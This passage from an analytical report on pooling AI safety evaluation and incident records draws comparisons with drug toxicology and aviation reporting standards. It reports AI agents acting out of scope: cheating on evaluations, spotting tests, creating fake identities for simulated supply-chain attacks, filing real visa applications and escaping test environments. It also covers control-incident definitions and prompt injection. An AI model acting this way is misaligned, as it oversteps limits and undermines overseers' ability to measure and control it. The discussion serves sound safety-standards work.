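For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was no other result to compare it with. Scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of the 181 groups where more than one organisation had reported the same metric.

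The software usually can't explain these gaps, because 96.5% of results lack at least one of the few settings it checks for. As with the anaesthetic in Bayer's rat studies, a setting that nobody recorded can't appear on a list of differences. On 180 pairings that both developers and outsiders had tested, developers' reports contained none of the basic settings, while outsiders' reports contained 16.6% of them on average.

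The 5% threshold is also crude because it ignores chance. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two runs under identical conditions will differ by more than five percentage points about 44% of the time. With 10,000 questions, a gap of four points would be far too large to be due to chance, but the software would not flag it.

The software merges variant names, which fixes the problem of the two spellings of Claude. But Ghosh and colleagues' example variants include both "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613", which is a particular dated version. Merging them may be fine for measuring general ability, but in a safety comparison it could mix versions that behave differently.

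A label that records only who ran a test can mislead readers. METR is independent of OpenAI, so its test of GPT-5.6 Sol would count as a third-party result. But METR discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. Readers would want to know about this review, even though METR says it changed none of its conclusions.

### When the harness changes what the model can do

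For agents, a harness often does more than ask questions. It may also include a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and lets it work through a task in many steps. Batzner and colleagues report these scores on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research:

| Model | Claude Code scaffold | CORE-Agent scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.2% | 51.1% |
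| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 42.2% |

Opus 4.5 scores far higher than the older model with Claude Code but lower with CORE-Agent. An analyst who had only the older model's Claude Code score and Opus 4.5's CORE-Agent score would conclude that the two models were equally good.

An even larger effect appeared in September 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

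| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from the same model. News outlets, including The Next Web, compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web later acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

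In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI had already shown how much the harness mattered for Sol. The two settings were retained reasoning and compaction, which the Provider Adapter also uses.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, with labels, because they have different uses. Scores from the Standard harness show how models compare under the same conditions. Scores from the Provider Adapter come closer to what a model can do with its own company's tools, which matters more for judging whether the model could do something dangerous.

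### What safety evaluations need in addition

Every Eval Ever has fields for many of these settings, but not for everything that affects a safety result. Official guidance is also incomplete. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, says consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". A 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out tests of safeguards and agents.

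A safety record first needs the exact version of the model and the state of its safeguards, because the model's name alone may not identify them. OpenAI supplied two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol for METR's test, the final one and a "railfree" one that presumably had some restrictions removed.

OpenAI's own test of whether models stay within their permitted targets shows why a result must record which safeguards were in place. Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI says Sol had no production safeguards in the test, but its announcement doesn't say whether Astra had them. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the announcement also omitted less flattering results from outside testers.

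In those outside tests, Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated supply-chain attacks on people who maintain open-source software. Such attacks plant malicious code in software that others depend on. Astra therefore looks perfectly behaved in OpenAI's test and much less well behaved in the others. The tests were different, so both findings can be true, but averaging them as measures of "staying in scope" would make no sense.

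A record should also include the tools and internet access the model had and the exact instructions it was given. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents had live internet access so that they could download tools, and OpenAI reports that Sol took two unsanctioned actions. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack but didn't explain what they could do on the open internet, which AISI thinks may have contributed to those actions. A rival's model might behave better in a similar test just because its instructions were clearer.

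A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring only if the evaluator tried hard to get a high one. Astra, for example, would have seemed to fail most of ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and low reasoning effort. Two developers can both report that a model "could not" complete an attack even if one worked on it for an afternoon and the other for a month. The record should therefore include the reasoning effort, the limits on time and text, and how much work the evaluators put into improving the prompts and tools.

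The number of attempts matters for a similar reason. The software developer Simon Willison notes that Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of working out what a program does from its compiled code. If every task gave it the same independent chance *p* of success, then:

1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.992, so *p* ≈ 0.70

A rival model that scored 75% in one attempt might therefore be better. For harmful behaviour, a 1% chance of a dangerous answer per attempt becomes about a 63% chance of at least one over 100 attempts.

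Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI lists this as a limitation of its results on Astra's behaviour, and METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment. Evaluators can count the runs in which a model's reasoning mentions being tested, but only if they can read the reasoning. METR had access to Sol's raw reasoning, which many outside evaluators would not have. The record should include how many runs the evaluators could check. Otherwise, a developer that gives outsiders less access will seem to have models that suspect a test less often.

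Finally, the record must include a definition of cheating and a rule for scoring it. METR's three estimates of Sol's time horizon (11.3, 71 and over 270 hours) come from three different scoring rules. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 40 hours for the first estimate and 13 to 11,400 hours for the second. The second interval is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

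Definitions of cheating vary between evaluators. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment as well as using forbidden strategies. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI counts actions that are out of scope or explicitly prohibited, and that it found attempts to cheat in 12.6% of Sol's runs and 7.8% of runs by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If a model used a bug that no rule mentioned, METR would call it cheating and AISI might not. Their rates therefore shouldn't be averaged together, even for the same model.

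### Pooling scores, answers or tests

Developers could pool their evaluations in three ways, which support different conclusions:

| What developers share | What an analyst can do | What an analyst still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Final scores with their settings | Find gaps in testing, follow broad trends, and compare scores whose settings match | Rescore the answers or remove flawed items |
| Item-level results | Apply one scoring rule to everyone, match identical items and estimate their difficulty | Undo a difference in safeguards, tools or effort |
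| Access to models, for one evaluator to run a shared test | Compare models under the same conditions | Assume that those conditions suit every model or resemble ordinary use |

Item-level results with each run labeled for cheating would have solved the problem with METR's three figures, since a rival could apply its own rule. Item-level results also help with contamination, which happens when a model has seen test items during training. After Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, OpenAI was concerned about contamination and built an internal version with 20 newer flaws. If each item had a date, analysts could keep only those newer than every model's training data.

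With item-level results, analysts can even compare models that took different parts of a test. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty *b*. In its simplest form:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of success on an item of difficulty 0, but only 27% on an item of difficulty 2. Two developers could get these scores from equally able models because one chose harder items. To put both scores on the same scale, the developers need to use some of the same items or test some of the same models. The method also assumes that all the items test the same ability, which is doubtful for a mixture of hacking, deception and biology.

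*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows how related methods can separate the sources of variation in a score. This requires a lot of item-level data, and public collections of such data are growing. OpenEval has over 225,000 items and 8 million responses, and its schema stores the instructions, settings and tools with each response.

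Rerunning a shared test gives the fairest comparison, but it is expensive. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all 230,000 results in their database would cost at most about $370,000. That estimate assumes short questions and leaves out agents. ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra, at six effort levels on each of two harnesses, cost about $358,500 in total.

Shared tests tend to be small because of the cost. UK AISI compared seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs, an average of about 17 per model. If a model did nothing wrong in 17 independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence. Developers could together run many more tests, so pooling their item-level results would still be worthwhile for rare events, provided they agreed on the settings first.

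### An illustrative evaluation record

This invented record describes the security test in which the agent from incident A-0031 reached another company's server:

| Field | Illustrative entry | Type of value |
|---|---|---|
| Record | E-0112, linked to incident A-0031 | Record numbers |
| Evaluator | The developer's own security team; no outside review | List |
| Dates | 2 to 9 March 2026 | Dates |
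| Model | M-3, internal build 0412, unreleased | Identifier |
| How the model ran | Developer's own servers, software version 5.2 | List and version |
| Test | Network Intrusion Set, version 3; 200 tasks, each with a content code | Name, version and number |
| Harness and scaffold | H-2, version 1.8; reasoning kept between steps | Name, version and settings |
| Instructions | Full text attached; allowed targets listed; internet use forbidden | File and list |
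| Tools and permissions | Run code: yes. Change files: test folder only. Internet: no | List, with a value for each |
| Safeguards | Refusal of hacking requests: off. Network block: on. Live monitor: on | List, with a status for each |
| Effort | Maximum reasoning; 2 million tokens per attempt; two engineers spent three weeks on prompts and tools | List and numbers |
| Attempts | 10 per task, 2,000 runs in total | Numbers |
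| Outcomes | 860 honest successes, 100 successes by cheating, 1,040 failures | Numbers |
| Cheating rule | Any forbidden action or use of a bug in the test environment; counts as a failure | Definition and list |
| Main score | 43% of runs succeeded | Number, unit and direction |
| Other scores | 45.3% without the cheating runs; 48% with cheating as success; 62% of tasks solved honestly at least once | Numbers and units |
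| Signs of test awareness | Mentioned in 340 runs; evaluators could read the reasoning in all 2,000 | Numbers |
| Item-level file | Prompts, responses, tool calls, scores and cheating labels | File |

Suppose a rival runs the same 200 tasks on its own model, with one attempt each and refusals on, and reports that 30% of runs succeeded without cheating. The different number of attempts doesn't matter, because the first developer's 43% is also a rate per run. If the rival had counted cheating as success, the analyst could use 48% instead. But neither record shows how many of the rival's failures were refusals by a model that could have completed the task. The item-level file might identify some of the refusals, but somebody would have to rerun the test with refusals off to learn what the model would have done instead.

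## Pooling records that were not kept to a common standard

Drug companies and aviation bodies have pooled records that were not kept to a common standard, and what they learned depended heavily on the question they asked. Excluding such records would rule out everything firms wrote down before they agreed on a standard. That includes records of old incidents, which can't be rerun to fill a gap the way a developer can sometimes rerun a test.

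For AI incidents, the case for agreeing on a standard first looks strong. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another public collection of AI incidents and controversies, as they stood in May 2024. The two shared only six fields: an incident number, a title, a description, a date, the system's developer and its deployer. Only the AI Incident Database listed who was harmed, and only AIAAIC listed the country and sector. Neither contained enough detail to judge severity easily. Agarwal and Nene therefore recommend standard fields so that analysts can combine databases.

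Without them, anyone counting incidents by sector across both databases would have to read each description in the AI Incident Database and work out the sector.

### Old toxicology reports on paper

Thirteen drug companies pooled data from their old toxicology reports in eTOX, a European project that ran from January 2010 to December 2016. Most of the reports were paper files or scanned PDFs. Sanz, Pognan and colleagues report in *Legacy data sharing to improve drug safety assessment* that the final database held 8,196 studies of 1,947 compounds. The eTOX Consortium's *IMI1 Final Project Report* (2017) gives 8,047 studies, perhaps from an earlier count.

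Cases, Briggs and colleagues (2014), in *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction*, describe how a report got into the database:

1. The company that owned the report cleared it for sharing.
2. The company or a contractor copied out the results, keeping the original wording.
3. The company checked the copy and sent it to Lhasa Limited, a non-profit that hosted the database.
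4. Lhasa checked the entries against the project's rules and passed any new terms to a team of curators.
5. A curator matched each new term to a preferred one, and a second scientist checked the match.
6. Lhasa added the preferred term to the database beside the original.

By the end, the curators had mapped 105,000 terms for findings to 7,300 preferred ones, or about 14 to one. Pathologists' terms took the longest. *Value of shared preclinical safety studies* (Briggs, Barber and colleagues, 2014) reports that by April 2014 the curators had mapped 98% of the terms for organs but only 67% of those for microscopic findings. Cases and colleagues give a figure of 97% for the August release, but it covers all the standardised fields and presumably includes many easy terms, so it is a poor guide to how much of the pathology had been mapped.

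Rivals could take part because Lhasa acted as a neutral host. A company could share a study's results with the other members while Lhasa kept the compound's chemical structure secret. In August 2014 companies were withholding the structures of 515 of the 1,403 compounds. Clearing reports was still slow, and by the end of 2012 only half of the companies had contributed any. The eTOX Consortium later recommended that similar projects agree early on how much data each company should share openly.

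The project cost more than planned. IMIM (2010), a participating research institute in Barcelona, announced a five-year budget of €13 million. Briggs and colleagues put the total funding at €18.7 million over seven years. That is about €2,300 per study, though the money also paid for software and nearly 200 models for predicting toxicity.

Briggs and colleagues describe how one company used the database. Two early drug candidates had each reduced red blood cells and increased platelets in rats. Both contained a benzoic acid group, and chemists wondered whether removing it would solve the problem.

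A first search found that 18% of compounds with a benzoic acid group had caused blood changes, compared with 26% of all compounds. Briggs and colleagues took this as evidence against the chemists' idea. But only 1.1% of the 1,214 compounds in the database, or roughly 13, had the group. Eighteen per cent of 13 is about two compounds and 26% is about three, so the comparison provides almost no evidence either way.

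The second search, for compounds that had caused the same combination of blood changes, was more useful. It found 20. Two of these acted on a related target and had a similar structure, but with a different ring in place of the benzene ring. They had affected dogs as well as rats. This suggested that the target was responsible, although the compounds' similar chemistry could also have played a part. The company got this lead from two compounds that somebody else had tested, and didn't need to know how common the blood changes were.

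Rates from the same database are much less reliable. Of the 1,200 compounds with microscopic findings, 403 had harmed the liver, but only 949 had any liver data. Briggs and colleagues say that studies differed in which organs they examined. If the liver was never examined for the other 251 compounds, the share that harmed the liver is 403 out of 949, or 42%. If it was examined and normal results were left out of the reports, the share is 403 out of 1,200, or 34%. Briggs and colleagues also counted a finding as negative unless the original report attributed it to the drug, even if the report included no opinion on the cause.

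eTOX is also only a partial exception to the rule that standards come first. Most of the studies probably followed international guidelines on how to test a drug, even though the companies wrote up the results differently. The curators also took many preferred terms from existing vocabularies, including SEND's. They were translating descriptions of broadly similar experiments, which is easier than making the experiments similar afterwards.

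### Pilots' own accounts

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) starts with much less structure. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics describe in their own words something that went wrong or nearly did. NASA has collected over 2 million of these reports since 1976. It now receives about 100,000 a year, according to Wiles in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. Reporting is voluntary and confidential, and the FAA offers limited immunity from penalties to people who report within ten days.

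Analysts add the structure later. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within three working days and give it a broad category. They also combine reports of the same event into one record, which prevents some double counting. If a report describes a hazard that needs attention, they send an alert, without names, to an organisation that can deal with it. They issue 120 to 160 alerts and similar notices a year, roughly one for every 600 to 800 reports (NASA, 2021).

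One report is enough to raise an alert. If a pilot reports that new lights make a taxiway look like a runway, the airport can inspect them, and it hardly matters how many other pilots noticed the lights and said nothing.

Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) can't show how often pilots confuse taxiways with runways, because nobody knows what share of such events pilots report. The offer of immunity probably makes the reports less representative too, since a pilot who may have broken a rule has more reason to file one. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* also says that the agency does not verify reports.

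The public database is also a selection, containing what NASA describes as the "most engaging, pertinent" reports. A rise in drone reports there could reflect only analysts' growing interest in drones.

NASA has also tried to measure event rates with a separate survey of pilots. *Aviation Safety*, a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, includes survey estimates of the hours and flights pilots flew, so the survey did collect exposure data. But *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) describes a report that concluded nobody should use the survey to measure rates or trends.

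### Airspace codes that did not correspond

ASRS analysts can reread a pilot's account and apply a new category to it. Someone who has only another organisation's codes has fewer options.

A monitoring group in the Asia-Pacific region collects records of aircraft that stray from their assigned height or route. ICAO's Asia-Pacific office (2023) wanted to use these records to study the risk of mid-air collisions, so it proposed a mapping from the group's 23 codes to ICAO's occurrence categories. Several of the codes did not fit well:

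| What the monitoring code covers | Proposed ICAO categories | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers make a mistake when handing over an aircraft | Mid-air collision; air traffic management | The first applies only if more than one aircraft was involved |
| Weather makes an aircraft change height | Turbulence; wind shear or thunderstorm; icing | Somebody has to know what the weather was |
| An aircraft suddenly can't hold its height, for example after an engine failure | Non-engine failure; loss of control in flight | ICAO has a separate category for engine failures |
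| Controllers apply reduced vertical separation to an aircraft not approved for it | None | No category matches |
| Controllers apply reduced horizontal separation to an aircraft that doesn't meet the requirements | Air traffic management; navigation | A very similar event gets two categories |

Mistakes in handing over aircraft are the most common kind of height deviation in the region, and they often involve only one aircraft. ICAO's mid-air collision category includes near collisions and loss of separation, both of which require a second aircraft. An analyst who mapped these mistakes to that category without checking how many aircraft were involved would greatly exaggerate the number of collision risks. The analyst can check this only if the original record gives the number of aircraft.

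The thresholds for recording an alert also differ. ICAO's category includes every genuine alert from an aircraft's collision-avoidance system. The monitoring group records an alert only if the aircraft was at cruising level and then moved at least 300 feet from its assigned height. If an alert led a crew to climb 200 feet, the event would fit ICAO's category but be missing from the group's records, and mapping those records to ICAO's category could not add it.

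Mapping can also lose information. The group estimates collision risk from how long a deviation lasted and how crowded the airspace was. In one busy corridor, a deviation of 9.25 seconds is enough to raise the estimated risk above the target. If analysts kept only the new category, they could not distinguish that deviation from an equally long one in nearly empty airspace.

### Sorting 6,639 incidents by machine

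eTOX took years partly because people did the mapping by hand. Language models can sort incident reports far more quickly, and a recent study provides an unusually frank account of how well they do it.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, ranks the ten main security risks of applications built on language models, largely by expert vote. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared the experts' votes with 6,639 incidents. Of these, 6,297 came from security advisories, which are technical notices about flaws in software. The other 342 came from AIAAIC's summaries of news stories about harm. Three language models each assigned every incident to one of 20 categories or to none, and their votes decided the label.

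Lambros and Wilson then measured precision, the share of incidents given a label that fit it. Precision ranged from 93% for the best categories to 13% for "vector and embedding weaknesses", which concern how some systems store text as numbers so they can search it. It was low mainly where categories overlapped.

An analyst can correct a count for such errors if recall is known too. Recall is the share of incidents truly in a category that the models find:

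estimated true count = labelled incidents × precision / recall

If the models put 100 incidents in a category with 13% precision and 65% recall, the estimated true number of incidents in that category is 100 × 0.13 / 0.65 = 20. Lambros and Wilson used a more elaborate version of this correction that also carries the uncertainty through to the final ranking.

The correction can be no more accurate than the measurements it uses, and these were far better for the advisories. All 323 of the dedicated precision checks used advisories. For the news-based reports, Lambros and Wilson had to start from an assumed precision of 50% and, in 16 of the 20 categories, an assumed recall of about 1%. Without adjustment, the assumptions for those 16 categories would turn ten labelled news reports into an estimated 500 real incidents.

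The results for advisories don't automatically carry over to news stories. An engineer writing an advisory usually names the flaw, while a journalist describes who got hurt. The categories of harm also overlap more. For example, a political deepfake could count as misinformation, as abuse of AI by an attacker, or as the use of video to get round a safety filter.

One of the main results, that misinformation ranked second by incidents but 13th in the experts' vote, depends on these weaker data. Lambros and Wilson warn that the incident ranking is based on news-based reports whose precision they did not measure.

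One reviewer, the project's author, created the answer key by labelling 1,200 incidents without seeing the models' answers, then looking at those answers and making a final decision. The reviewer's first labels disagreed with the models in about 900 cases (75%), but the final labels disagreed in only 553, so the reviewer seems to have switched to the models' answer about 350 times. Some of those changes were probably right, but they make the answer key less independent of the models it is supposed to test.

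Lambros and Wilson also give conflicting accounts of incidents that fit none of the 20 categories. They report in one passage that the models' consensus put 2,394 incidents (36%) outside every category, but in another that the classifier never chose "none", although about 38% of the incidents in the answer key belonged there. The two passages may describe different classifiers. If the second description applies to the published counts, more than a third of the incidents could be in categories where they don't belong.

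The classifier's counts were more accurate for ranking the categories than for estimating their sizes. The ranking based on those counts had a correlation of 0.918 with the ranking from the answer key. The study has not been peer reviewed, but its method looks adequate for learning which kinds of security flaw are common.

It would be much less suitable for comparing developers. Suppose two developers each have 40 incidents of the same kind. The first publishes its incidents in advisories, where the models recognise 90% of them. The second developer's incidents are reported in the news, where the models recognise 45%. The first developer would appear to have 36 incidents and the second 18.

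The same errors are only a nuisance to someone looking for new hazards. A researcher who wants examples of vector and embedding weaknesses can read every record with that label and discard the seven out of eight that are mislabelled. This is much faster than reading all 6,639 records, although the researcher would still miss any examples that the models labelled as something else.

### What a later mapping can repair

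A mapping can repair a difference between two firms' records if the records still contain the facts that it needs:

| Difference | What an analyst can do later |
|---|---|
| The firms use different words for the same thing | Merge the words |
| One firm uses narrower categories | Combine them into the broader ones, but not split the broader ones without more detail |
| One firm has a lower reporting threshold | Apply the higher threshold to both, if the records show how large each event was |
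| One firm did not record a fact | Ask whether anyone remembers it or has another record of it |

Records that were not kept to a common standard can still be pooled to find hazards and share lessons. One well-documented case proves that a failure can happen, however many other cases went unreported. A developer that reads how a rival's agent got out of its test environment can check its own network for the same flaw, even if the two companies define "incident" differently.

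Missing records affect rates, comparisons between firms and trends over time. In comparisons and trends, a difference in record-keeping can look like a difference in safety. For these purposes, firms have to agree in advance on the threshold, the unit of exposure and the main conditions to record, but they can leave much of the vocabulary until later.

Some comparisons are possible without such an agreement because each record contains its own baseline. In eTOX, 341 of the compounds that the original toxicologists judged to have caused liver damage also had results for a particular liver enzyme. The toxicologists judged that 135 of these compounds (40%) had caused a change in the enzyme too. They could judge both effects against the controls in their own study, so differences between laboratories mattered less. AI developers could do something similar by testing a model with a safeguard on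 and then off, under otherwise identical settings. Different developers' scores might not be comparable, but the change that the safeguard made would be safer to pool.

Firms can pool safety data without a complete common standard, but only if they recorded certain facts at the time. If a developer doesn't save an agent's permissions when an incident happens, a better mapping program won't recover them later. A language model could supply a plausible guess, but the pool would then contain a guess that looked just like an observed fact.

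## Who writes, enforces and revises a shared standard

AI developers will save a record of an agent's permissions at the time of an incident only if they have a reason to. Drug companies began using the SEND data format because of a regulator. Industry volunteers wrote the format, but companies held back until the FDA was ready to accept it. In aviation, government and industry write the accident categories together and have revised them many times. Several organisations began similar work for AI in 2026, but none can yet both write a detailed standard and make developers everywhere use it.

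### Fourteen years from a working group to a requirement

Walker's *SEND in the Data*, a 2015 blog post by a member of the SEND team, dates SEND to 2002, when people from drug companies, contract laboratories and software vendors began working on it together. Few companies then sent the FDA animal data in electronic form, and companies didn't want to spend money on SEND before the agency accepted it.

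Prospects improved in 2007, when the FDA took a renewed interest. The team worked until 2009 to match the format to a newer version of the standard for human trials, according to PHUSE's *The Roadmap for Nonclinical Data Standards and Elements to Improve Data Access*. The FDA tested a draft, the team made changes and took public comments, and version 3.0 came out in May 2011.

Guidance from December 2014 gave companies two years' notice that SEND would become compulsory. The FDA phased it in by the date on which a study started:

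| Studies starting from | Where SEND became compulsory |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2016 | Applications to sell new drugs, generic drugs and certain biological products |
| 18 December 2017 | Certain applications to test a drug on people |
| March 2023 | Applications to the FDA's biologics centre |

Companies therefore did not have to convert old reports, and laboratories knew well in advance which studies would need the format.

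By 2024 the FDA's drug centre had over 10,000 datasets, and the requirement probably explains most of them. Even the companies that moved early were partly preparing for the FDA. Walker reports that in 2015 many were already asking laboratories for SEND files, partly so that they could try out studies with the agency before the end of the year.

Voluntary sharing can also produce a lot of data. Companies contributed thousands of old studies to eTOX without being required to. The project's curators then had to match the terms by hand, whereas the FDA's requirement made companies format each study themselves while it was still recent.

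BioCelerate's members chose to donate studies to its pool. Most of these studies were in SEND by June 2019, when companies already had to produce SEND files for the FDA. The FDA requirement did not oblige companies to share data with rivals, but it made sharing much easier.

A company could meet the FDA's requirements with files that lacked facts needed for pooling, a limit that matters for AI. Many companies did so in the studies that Carfagna and colleagues checked. According to Walker, the FDA wanted to phase out paper and improve its scientific reviews, which mostly concern one drug at a time.

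Toxicologists had noticed the gap early. When PHUSE surveyed four organisations and 11 individuals, respondents ranked historical control data among the most important things to standardise. PHUSE expected it to be harder to standardise than most of the other items.

### New categories and broken trends

Aviation's joint team has two chairs, one from ICAO and one from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Neither the UN agency nor the American group of government and industry can run it alone. The team's record of revisions runs from version 4.1 in June 2004 to version 4.7 in December 2017. Many of the changes are small, such as a clearer note for helicopters, but some moved events from one category to another:

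| Revision | Change | What an analyst needs to recode old records |
|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | Bird strikes got their own category instead of going under "other" | Whether a bird was involved |
| April 2013 | A new wildlife category replaced the one for animals on runways and took other animals out of the bird category | The kind of animal |
| October 2013 | Passengers' illnesses moved from cabin safety to a new medical category | Whether the person was ill or injured |

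Each change made the categories more useful, but it also meant that counts from before and after it could not be compared directly. Suppose an airline has 100 cabin safety events every year, 60 of which are passengers falling ill. When those 60 move to the new medical category in 2014, its cabin safety count drops to 40. Someone who didn't know about the new category would think the cabin had become much safer.

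A mapping between versions solves this if the old records contain enough detail. ICAO suggests that users replace "other" with the bird category wherever an old record describes a bird strike. For illnesses, an analyst could instead convert the new records back by adding passengers' medical emergencies to the cabin total. This is easier because the coders have already separated those cases, but it loses the detail the new category added.

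If there are too many old records to read, analysts can recode a random sample. If 60 of 100 sampled cabin events turn out to be illnesses, about 60% of the old total belongs in the medical category, give or take ten percentage points at 95% confidence. Analysts can use this estimate to correct the trend, but not to identify which unread records to move. Each airline would need its own sample, since an airline with long flights and older passengers probably has more illnesses.

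A change to a category's definition is harder to notice when the name stays the same. The bird category existed in both 2010 and 2014, but only the 2010 definition mentioned other wildlife. An analyst can't tell from the word "bird" alone which definition the coder used, so each record also needs the version number.

The team dealt with drones mostly without adding categories. In 2011 it added notes on aircraft that lose their data link, in 2013 it extended the definition of an occurrence to approved unmanned aircraft, and in 2017 it put exhausted batteries under "fuel related". Analysts can therefore compare drones with other aircraft, using a separate field for the type of aircraft. A standard for AI incidents could likewise use existing categories for agents' failures that resemble older ones, such as a program deleting the wrong files.

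SEND's editors had an easier task when they extended the format beyond the general toxicology and cancer studies that version 3.0 covered. Adding a table for heart monitoring, for example, doesn't change existing counts, because the new table holds data that the older ones didn't.

### The American measures of October 2026

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed a voluntary accord with him the week before. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* quotes their promise to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices".

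The task force soon had an incident to deal with. Anthropic had been testing a model on a practice copy of a government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them.

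The task force responded that companies must report such incidents. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but did not specify any penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force agreed to create ways for developers to send the government "early warnings and systemized notifications". The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, leads the work on reporting. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* adds that the meeting established the group for 120 days. If that period began on the day of the meeting, it ends on 12 February 2027, so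 the group has little time to write a reporting format and will not have time to revise it.

The most detailed document came out the next day. NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* lists it as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. NIST published it jointly with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. They set out ten voluntary practices and two definitions, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises:

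- A control incident is one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight.
- A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

Hoefer points out that a control incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. He thinks the visa applications look like one. The Hugging Face break-in probably would be one too, since nobody had told the agents to leave their test environment. California officials, however, decided it fell below the state's reporting threshold.

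The agencies also want developers to keep records of tool calls and other actions that a safeguard rejected. This would help analysts compare developers who log every attempted break-out with those who log only successful ones. If all of them kept the rejected attempts, an analyst could count both attempted and successful break-outs for every developer.

The word "uninstructed" may cause trouble, however, because the agencies treat an action as instructed if it came from a prompt injection, which is text planted by an attacker to direct the agent. Suppose two developers' agents each read a web page with hidden instructions and then copy private files. The first developer finds the hidden text and leaves the event out of its control incidents. The second doesn't find it and reports a control incident. The first developer's agent would then appear more obedient only because its developer investigated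 better. A pool should therefore include both events and record where the instruction came from, if known.

### Who could write the standard, and who could require it

NIST is the most obvious American candidate to write and revise a standard. Its staff had already proposed two categories at a workshop in May, one for attacks on AI systems and the other for harm from misuse or malfunction. Both appear in the slides for NIST's *AI Incident Response*.

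The workshop's 400 or so participants also discussed common formats for reporting incidents and consistent terms for classifying them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. NIST plans to update its general guidance on responding to incidents and to examine how organisations share information about AI. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* notes that the plan has no deadlines.

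NIST also has the beginnings of a joint team. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a group within NIST's AI consortium, which works on monitoring and containing agents, commented on the October practices. Developers could help draft the categories there, as airlines and manufacturers do in aviation. But NIST's practices are voluntary, so another body would have to enforce a standard, as the FDA does.

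| Body | What it could contribute | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | A reporting framework that many countries could adopt | It can't require reports |
| European Commission | Reporting templates backed by a legal duty and fines | Lawyers dispute whether the duty covers unreleased models |
| NIST | Definitions, regular revisions and a group of developers to consult | Its guidance is voluntary |
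| White House task force | Pressure to report quickly, and a channel for doing so | It has named no penalty and has a term of 120 days |
| Linux Foundation | Open drafting of the SAFE exchange | Companies can decline to join |
| Developers | Knowledge of their own systems, and examples such as OpenAI's framework | They would be setting the terms of their own scrutiny |

The European Commission's role is the most like the FDA's. It could require developers to report on a form based on somebody else's standard, just as the FDA adopted a format from CDISC, a private organisation. The Commission would still receive only incidents above the legal threshold, so developers would need to use the same form voluntarily for everything else. California and New York could ask for the same fields, so that developers wouldn't have to write a different report for each government.

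The Linux Foundation's consultation could supply part of the standard's text. Infosecurity Magazine describes a proposal for independent governance in which no single vendor could control the findings. The exchange would apply equally to open and proprietary systems, so developers that release their models' weights could take part. The EvalEval Coalition already has a working format for evaluation results, though the format would need more fields for safeguards and permissions.

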